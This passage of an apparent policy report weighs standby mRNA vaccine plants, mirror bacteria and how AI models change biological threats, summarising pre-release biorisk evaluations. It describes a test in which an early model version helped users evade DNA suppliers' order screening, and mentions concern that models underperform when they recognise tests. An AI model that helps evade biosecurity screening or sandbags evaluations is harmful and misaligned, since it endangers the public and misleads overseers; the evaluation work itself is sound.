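Other groups propose vaccines alongside these measures. The Centre for Future Generations' *Reinforcing biosecurity* combines early detection, a 100-day vaccine and germicidal light. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for funding for disease surveillance, medical defences and forensic work to trace an attack to its source. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (2025) prioritises systems that could design, test, make and distribute medical defences very quickly. None of these groups has used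 a common model to show how best to divide a fixed budget, and the arithmetic of doubling suggests that the best split depends on how fast the pathogen spreads.

The US health department's preparedness agency, ASPR (2026), estimates that federal medical defences need $66.9 billion over the fiscal years 2025 to 2029, and that funding at the proposed 2026 level would cover only half of that. Federal agencies already prefer technologies that work against many threats where possible, but must still pay for defences against known ones. rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats* proposes federal money for defences other than drugs and vaccines, because Project BioShield, the main fund for buying medical defences, covers only threats on an official list.

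### Why keep vaccine plants as well?

Esvelt himself wants governments to build rapid vaccine plants around the world. His objection is to depending on them.

Essential workers could get the first doses. Esvelt estimates that food, water, energy, policing, health care and critical manufacturing employ just over 10 per cent of Americans, or about 33 million people. Giving each of them two 30-microgram doses would take 2 kilograms of RNA, which one modelled production line could make in about three weeks. Quality tests would take another four to five weeks, so a line that started by about day 45 would have the doses ready by day 100.

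The workers would take weeks to become immune. If a first dose gave some protection after two weeks, as the COVID-19 vaccines did, and infections doubled every 7 days, the pathogen would have infected about 80 million people worldwide by then, or one person in 100. If the workers needed a second dose four weeks after the first and another two weeks to respond, the total would have reached about 1.3 billion. The workers would need respirators until the vaccine protected them, and without respirators a faster pathogen would infect many of them before then.

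Smaller quantities could help much earlier. Esvelt proposes that local teams sequence a new pathogen within a day of detecting an outbreak. Within ten days, manufacturers would supply 100,000 tests and 100,000 doses of an mRNA or similar vaccine for a trial among the contacts of known cases, a method called ring vaccination. The doses would take only 3 grams of RNA, a small fraction of one batch. If 1,000 infections doubled every 7 days, there would be about 2,700 after ten days, so the supply would provide about 37 doses per infection.

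But ten days is faster than anyone has managed. Quality tests alone normally take several weeks, so regulators would have to accept much lighter testing for these first doses. Ring vaccination works only if contacts become immune before they infect others, and people with influenza often pass it on about two and a half days after infection, which is too soon for the vaccine to protect them.

Vaccine plants are also useful in natural pandemics, and in the earlier illustration the odds of those alone bring a plant close to break-even. The risk of an engineered pathogen therefore adds to the case for a plant without having to justify its whole cost. A February essay in War on the Rocks (2026), a national security publication, criticised the United States for treating natural and deliberate outbreaks as one problem that the same capabilities can solve. That criticism applies more to intelligence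 and detection than to factories, because an mRNA plant makes vaccines for either kind of outbreak in the same way. In January another writer for War on the Rocks (2026) argued that Congress should restore mRNA research funding and that the Pentagon should make mRNA manufacturing for biodefence a priority.

The strongest technical argument for mRNA plants is that a vaccine designed after the release can match the actual pathogen. An attacker can choose a pathogen that a stockpile does not cover, but cannot plan around a vaccine that does not exist yet. If the attacker then changes the pathogen, manufacturers can change the vaccine's sequence. Time is again the limit, because an outbreak that doubles every 7 days would grow about 500-fold in the nine weeks that Moderna's 2022 booster took. Regulators could shorten the delay by agreeing in advance what evidence they would need for an updated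 vaccine during an attack.

A lack of funding could also delay vaccines. Gavi has set up a First Response Fund for the start of an emergency, but says the world still lacks a predictable source of money for deploying vaccines on the scale an engineered pandemic would require. Without one, poorer countries could wait for funding while infections doubled.

### Would standby plants deter an attacker?

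CEPI, Brown University's Pandemic Center and RAND argue in CEPI's *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026) that developing vaccines and drugs quickly would help societies "prevent, deter and respond to" biological weapons, including engineered ones. An attack is less attractive if the defender can soon limit the damage.

Esvelt agrees that advertised defences can deter some attackers, and cites the American smallpox vaccine stockpile, which he puts at 300 million doses. He expects such defences to deter governments, and to partly deter extremists who want to extort concessions. But he thinks people who want mass death for its own sake would stop only if they believed every attack open to them would fail.

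A plant that delivers vaccine after 100 days does not make an attack fail, so it deters less than a stockpile against the same disease. However, an attacker cannot avoid it simply by choosing another virus. Deterrence also depends on whether the attacker believes the plant will work, and attackers can read that BioNTech is closing Marburg and that Emergent lost three-quarters of its doses. Publishing the results of unannounced tests would improve a working plant's reputation, but would also reveal the weaknesses of a poor one.

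Nobody has measured how standby capacity affects an attacker's decisions. After a workshop, the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported that deterring biological attacks will need different means from the usual ones (CGSR, 2026). Deterrence is therefore best treated as a possible extra benefit, too uncertain to include when calculating whether a plant is worth its cost.

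### Pathogens with no known target

An mRNA plant can start quickly only if developers know which piece of the pathogen to encode, and for HIV nobody knows which would protect people. Dengue is difficult because some antibodies help the virus enter cells, so a poor vaccine can make a later infection worse. Developers have had the same worry about Zika, according to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026). If a new pathogen belonged to a family with this problem, regulators could hardly authorise a vaccine on antibody levels alone, and the longer trials might take most of the time the plant had saved.

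Warm plants could still speed up the search by making small batches of several candidates for parallel trials. If each of five candidates had an independent one-in-five chance of working, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one did. In practice their chances would not be independent, because the same gap in knowledge could cause all of them to fail.

Drugs are not a ready substitute for vaccines. The Radvac paper points out that many virus families with pandemic potential have no FDA-approved antiviral. Until researchers found a target, respirators, clean air and isolation would be the main protection.

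### Mirror bacteria

The most extreme hard case is mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many of life's molecules can take two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components, and mirror bacteria would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Scientists might be able to create them in the next ten to thirty years, according to RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026).

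The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise or destroy mirror bacteria. The bacteria might also escape natural predators and persist in soil, water or dust, so that people could catch them without meeting an infected person. The NTI's *Risky Business* warns that existing detection tools could miss them, although Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that detecting them may now be possible.

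An mRNA vaccine could not present a mirror protein to the immune system, because human cells can make proteins only from ordinary left-handed amino acids. The resulting antibodies would fit the wrong shape, and building more or faster factories would not change this.

Another type of vaccine might help a little. In *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections*, Kleinman, Torres and Wang injected mice with short mirror-image protein fragments attached to an ordinary carrier protein, plus an immune-boosting ingredient. Three fragments produced strong antibody responses. The experiment could not test whether the antibodies protect against infection, because mirror bacteria do not exist. Manufacturers would also have to make the fragments by chemical synthesis, which mRNA production lines cannot do, although an mRNA plant's filling lines and quality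 staff could still bottle and check the doses.

The same team tested mirror-image versions of four approved antibiotics on ordinary bacteria and found little or no effect. The ordinary drugs should likewise fail against mirror bacteria, because each pairing is the mirror image of the other. Kleinman and colleagues suggest that vaccines and antibiotics, possibly including new mirror-image versions of existing drugs, could likely offer "some limited protection". The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* considers it improbable that anyone could make new antibiotics quickly enough, and in large enough amounts, even for humans alone.

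Respirators and filtered buildings would matter more, but Snyder-Beattie is unsure whether a respirator that blocks 99 per cent of particles would be enough outdoors if the environment were contaminated. Finland and Switzerland have shelters built to withstand biological attack, but these would hold only about 0.2 per cent of the world's people. He wants researchers to test whether households could quickly turn ordinary rooms into clean ones with improvised filters and disinfectants.

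Preventing anyone from creating mirror bacteria is the only defence against them that clearly works. The J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genomics laboratory, estimates in *Risks of mirror bacteria* that making them would take a decade or more and a great deal of money. It can think of no benefit that would justify the risk, and recommends that nobody create them unless compelling evidence shows they are safe.

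## How does AI change the threat and the response?

AI could give more people the skill to make an engineered pathogen. It could also help vaccine developers work faster, and they have laboratories and money and can work openly.

### The newest models

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, independently tested OpenAI's latest flagship model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about practical laboratory problems, the model answered about 61 per cent correctly, about three points more than the previous flagship. Expert virologists scored 21.6 per cent. The model also improved a little on questions about human pathogens but did worse on molecular biology, and SecureBio saw no sudden jump in ability. The scores exclude questions the model refused, so they measure what it can do rather than what an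 ordinary user would get from it.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 "High" for biological and chemical risk, according to the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. When OpenAI first used this rating, Fortune (2025) explained that it means a model can meaningfully help novices create known threats. The next level, "Critical", concerns new and highly dangerous threats. To test for this, OpenAI asked two leading pandemic scientists to try to get ideas for new threats from a version without safeguards. They judged it weak at combining known concepts creatively (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). The scientists deliberately used simple prompts, as an adversary without specialist knowledge might, so the result does not show much about what a persistent expert could extract.

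Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, defines two thresholds for how much a model could help people make weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

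The newest of them, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Anthropic gave teams 16 hours and the model's help on two research tasks, one of which involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect only bacteria). Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for the feasibility of its plan, according to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

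Expert biologists who tried to misuse Mythos 5.1 gave it a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. They found quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more, figures that were guesses, and false reassurance about real obstacles. Testers who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward. Novices, who have the most to gain from the model's help, are therefore the least able to check it.

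These are mostly the companies' own judgements about products they want to sell. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he wants to know what score would have reached that threshold, and he doubts that Anthropic's method would catch a sudden change in advance. He also worries that models may underperform when they recognise that they are being tested.

### Novices at the keyboard and at the bench

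Two trials published in February 2026 compared novices with and without AI, one on computer tasks and the other in a real laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. All of them could search the internet, and a random half could also use the best chat models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy.

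| Task | Score or success rate without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (computer) | 5% | 28% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (computer) | 10% | 41% |
| Long written virology tasks (computer) | 58% | 53% |
| Growing human cells (laboratory) | 55% | 69% |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 7% | 5% |

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' average accuracy on the computer tasks from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent, a little over threefold. The paper describes this as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. With AI, the novices scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test than the average for expert virologists.

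Most of this advantage disappeared in the lab. Only nine of the 153 people completed the core tasks, four of them with AI. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and learned to grow cells about six days sooner.

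The models were most useful for tasks where a person could follow written instructions and try again. They helped least with designing and assembling DNA, because they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users trusted their models less as the weeks went by.

The trial gave novices several things that an attacker would have to find for himself, including an equipped laboratory, materials and eight weeks to work openly. It did not test whether anyone could produce a dangerous agent in quantity or spread it. These requirements still limit attackers, and a chat model cannot supply them. However, the trial used models that are now more than a year old and failed at DNA work, a kind of task at which newer models have improved. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would be much more informative about today's risk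 than another written test.

### The warnings of 2025

The companies' concern about novices began in 2025. That April, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent on the new Virology Capabilities Test, twice the experts' average. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used before, because it could not rule out that the model would help people acquire biological weapons (Anthropic, *System card*, 2025). In July, OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, its first product with the "High" rating, though it said it had no definitive evidence of such help. The laboratory trial suggests that the help available that summer was modest.

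Also in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which most of the experts did not expect until after 2030. o3 had probably reached that level already. With mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA and stronger safeguards on AI, the median fell back to 0.4 per cent.

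The rise of 1.2 percentage points can't be compared directly with the 1.3 per cent yearly chance of a pandemic at which the small standby scheme in the earlier illustration broke even. The break-even figure is for a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, which killed at least seven million people, and most epidemics that pass the experts' threshold would do less damage. The forecasts are also opinions about something that has never happened, and the experts gave them before the laboratory trial was published.

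### Models that write genomes

Chat models learn mainly from text, and they explain, plan, search and write code. Biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences and produce new ones. Chat models mostly help people who lack knowledge, while design models help people who already know what to do with a sequence.

The clearest example of a design model's ability came in September 2025, when researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using Evo, a model trained on the DNA of millions of organisms and viruses, to write complete bacteriophage genomes. They based the designs on a well-studied phage with only 11 genes. Of the roughly 300 designs they made and tested, 16 produced working viruses. Some grew faster than the natural phage, and a mixture of the new phages overcame bacteria that had become resistant to it.

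The phages were the first working viruses with whole genomes written by AI, but this is still a long way from designing a human pathogen. The phage is one of the simplest viruses known, the team started from a natural example, and about 95 per cent of the designs failed. Evo's developers had also excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. Finding the few designs that worked took a skilled laboratory, and testing a virus that infects people would be far more dangerous and harder to hide. The researchers' aim was medical, since phages can treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

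General-purpose AI models are also starting to do design work. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 had two hours to study unfamiliar RNA sequences and design better ones. It performed about as well as the best of 57 human specialists who had attempted the task. SecureBio asked a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers alone, and the rebuilt tools reached 78 to 107 per cent of the originals' performance. Restricting access to a design model therefore achieves less if a chat model can recreate it.

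### Filters and vetted access

AI companies' main defence is a classifier, a second program that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic sells the same model as Fable, which has strict filters and is open to everyone, and as Mythos, which has looser filters and is for vetted organisations. Filtering is difficult because vaccine research and weapons research involve many of the same questions. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 per cent, to reduce false alarms (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). But Fable still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic admitted that this made it unusable for professional biology and drug development.

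Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical research organisations, including vaccine developers, to apply for a version of its AI model with looser filters through an expanded verification programme. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes a separate life-science model with trust-based access. A government that runs a standby scheme should make sure its contractors and trial teams have this access before a pandemic, because applying during the first week could delay their work.

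SecureBio tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra would help users evade DNA suppliers' screening of orders. With the outer filters switched off, an early version refused only 2 per cent of these requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI corrected this before release, and every version with the full safeguards refused all the requests. The result supports outside testing and shows how much can depend on one layer of protection. People who download an open model can remove its safeguards altogether.

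### What AI adds to vaccine development

AI has produced measurable gains at several points in vaccine development, but few of them fall in the slowest stages.

**Choosing the antigen.** Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built VaxSeer, a system that predicts which flu strains will dominate and which vaccine strain will match them best. In a test on ten past flu seasons, its H3N2 choices matched the circulating viruses better than the World Health Organization's did in nine seasons, and its H1N1 choices did as well or better in six. Such predictions could shorten the months regulators and companies spend choosing a variant to target, a step that delayed the 2022 Omicron boosters. They would help less with a new virus, because VaxSeer learns from the history of a known one.

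**Designing the mRNA.** Many mRNA sequences encode the same protein, and some last longer in the body than others. In 2023 a team led by Baidu, the Chinese technology company, published LinearDesign, an algorithm that uses a method from language processing to find a highly stable sequence for the COVID-19 spike protein in 11 minutes. In mice, the best designs produced up to 128 times as much antibody as a conventionally optimised sequence. The main benefit would be a smaller dose, since design took only three days in 2020 and there is little time left to save. If better sequences cut the dose from 30 micrograms to 10, a modelled 30-litre line could make 3.3 billion doses a year instead of 1.1 billion. However, antibody levels do not rise in proportion to dose, and effects seen in mice are often smaller in people.

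**Finding new lipids.** Another MIT group made 584 ionisable lipids, measured how well each delivered mRNA, and trained a model on the results. The group then used the model to screen 40,000 virtual lipids and made the most promising ones. One delivered mRNA to muscle and immune cells in animals better than standard lipids did. This approach shortens years of laboratory screening, but it should be used between pandemics, because a new lipid needs its own safety trials and switching to one in an emergency would cause delays.

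**Running trials.** Pfizer used machine learning to find and query errors in the data from its COVID-19 vaccine trial. According to the company, the data were ready for review 22 hours after the trial had recorded enough cases, instead of the usual month or so. This is the most useful of the five time savings in an emergency because it shortens the wait between the last case and the first result. AI can also suggest where to recruit by predicting where infections will be common, but it cannot make volunteers' immune systems respond faster.

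Few measurements from working mRNA plants have been published. The closest evidence is the MIT reactor model described earlier, which doubled the yield of a difficult sequence, but that model is based on chemistry, not machine learning. If AI could tune the reaction for a new sequence within days, a standby plant would lose less output after a switch. Speeding up quality testing, which takes about a month, would be a better use of AI than tuning the reaction, though regulators would have to trust the faster method.

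AI may also let more people plan a defence. Anthropic paired biologists with specialists in using AI and asked them to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Teams of general microbiologists scored almost as well as teams with plant-disease experts, and graders could not reliably tell their plans apart. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. The experts' small advantage came from noticing technical problems that the AI missed. The exercise produced only written plans, so it does not show that the defences would have worked.

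### Trials, filling and delivery

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took 343 days in 2020, of which design, the first trial batch and the final review took 77. Even if AI had eliminated all three steps, 266 days would have remained, almost all of them spent on trials in people. Delivering a vaccine in 100 days depends much more on accepting immune markers as evidence of protection and starting production before approval than on better software.

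A smaller dose would also shift the shortage to filling. At 10 micrograms, one production line would need three filling lines instead of one. Staff would still have to inject every dose, and people would have to be willing to take it. Governments that expect AI to improve vaccines should therefore reserve relatively more filling capacity and budget for vaccinators.

Any time that AI saves in trials also strengthens the case for standby plants, because manufacturers then have less time to convert ordinary ones.

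### Does AI favour attack or defence?

People who think AI favours the attacker argue that an attacker needs only one success, chooses the time and place, and can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing. A defender has to detect the pathogen, test a vaccine, fill the vials, deliver them everywhere and persuade people to accept them. Small improvements in skill also add up across many attempts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people try and each has a one in 10,000 chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent. If AI makes each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance rises to 13 per cent, and at 2.6 times it reaches 23 per cent. AI might also increase how many people try.

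The opposite view is that faster design helps whoever can act on it. AI gives both attackers and vaccine companies ideas, but only the companies have factories to turn them into hundreds of millions of doses. They also have trained staff, responsive suppliers, and access to regulators and to AI models without the strictest filters. An attacker has to manage without most of this and stay hidden.

The disagreement depends on which physical obstacle AI removes first. Attackers are currently held back by hands-on laboratory work, which AI has made only slightly easier. Automated laboratories could change that. Turner describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out weeks of work on harmless organisms without human help, though OpenAI has not yet set a threshold for a worrying result. Better automation would help vaccine developers too, but trials and immune responses would still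 take weeks or months, a delay attackers don't face. On that reasoning, the balance could tilt towards attack as automation improves, unless governments use the time they have to shorten trials and keep plants running. The optimistic view also assumes that the manufacturing capacity exists, and BioNTech is about to close its largest German plant.

### Who is paying for factories?

The safeguards Anthropic lists for dangerous biology are classifiers, access controls, rewards for people who find flaws, quick responses to new ways around the filters, and protection against model theft. They all aim to prevent an attack and would not help a country make vaccine after one.

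In October 2025 OpenAI joined a $30 million investment in Valthos, whose software is meant to detect biological threats and help update medicines against them. The next month it led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a start-up that grew out of an mRNA company and uses AI to develop defences against biological threats. Neither company runs large vaccine plants. The $15 million invested in Red Queen Bio would cover about two weeks of Germany's standby fees, or keep one modelled mRNA production line ready for less than four months.

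The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, also promised in October 2025 to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The announcement did not mention vaccine factories, but two per cent of that money would keep one such line staffed, with its workers in practice, for ten years.

Little of the money spent to address AI risk appears to have gone to vaccine manufacturing. The large standby contracts were responses to COVID-19. Germany signed its contracts in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. CEPI pays for capacity mainly because of natural epidemics, although it now presents fast vaccines as a deterrent to engineered epidemics too.

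The American government has responded to the AI risk mainly by trying to keep dangerous material from people who might misuse it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and for the government to test advanced models for biological risks. Thirteen days after the plan came out, the health department announced that it was winding down mRNA vaccine development at BARDA.
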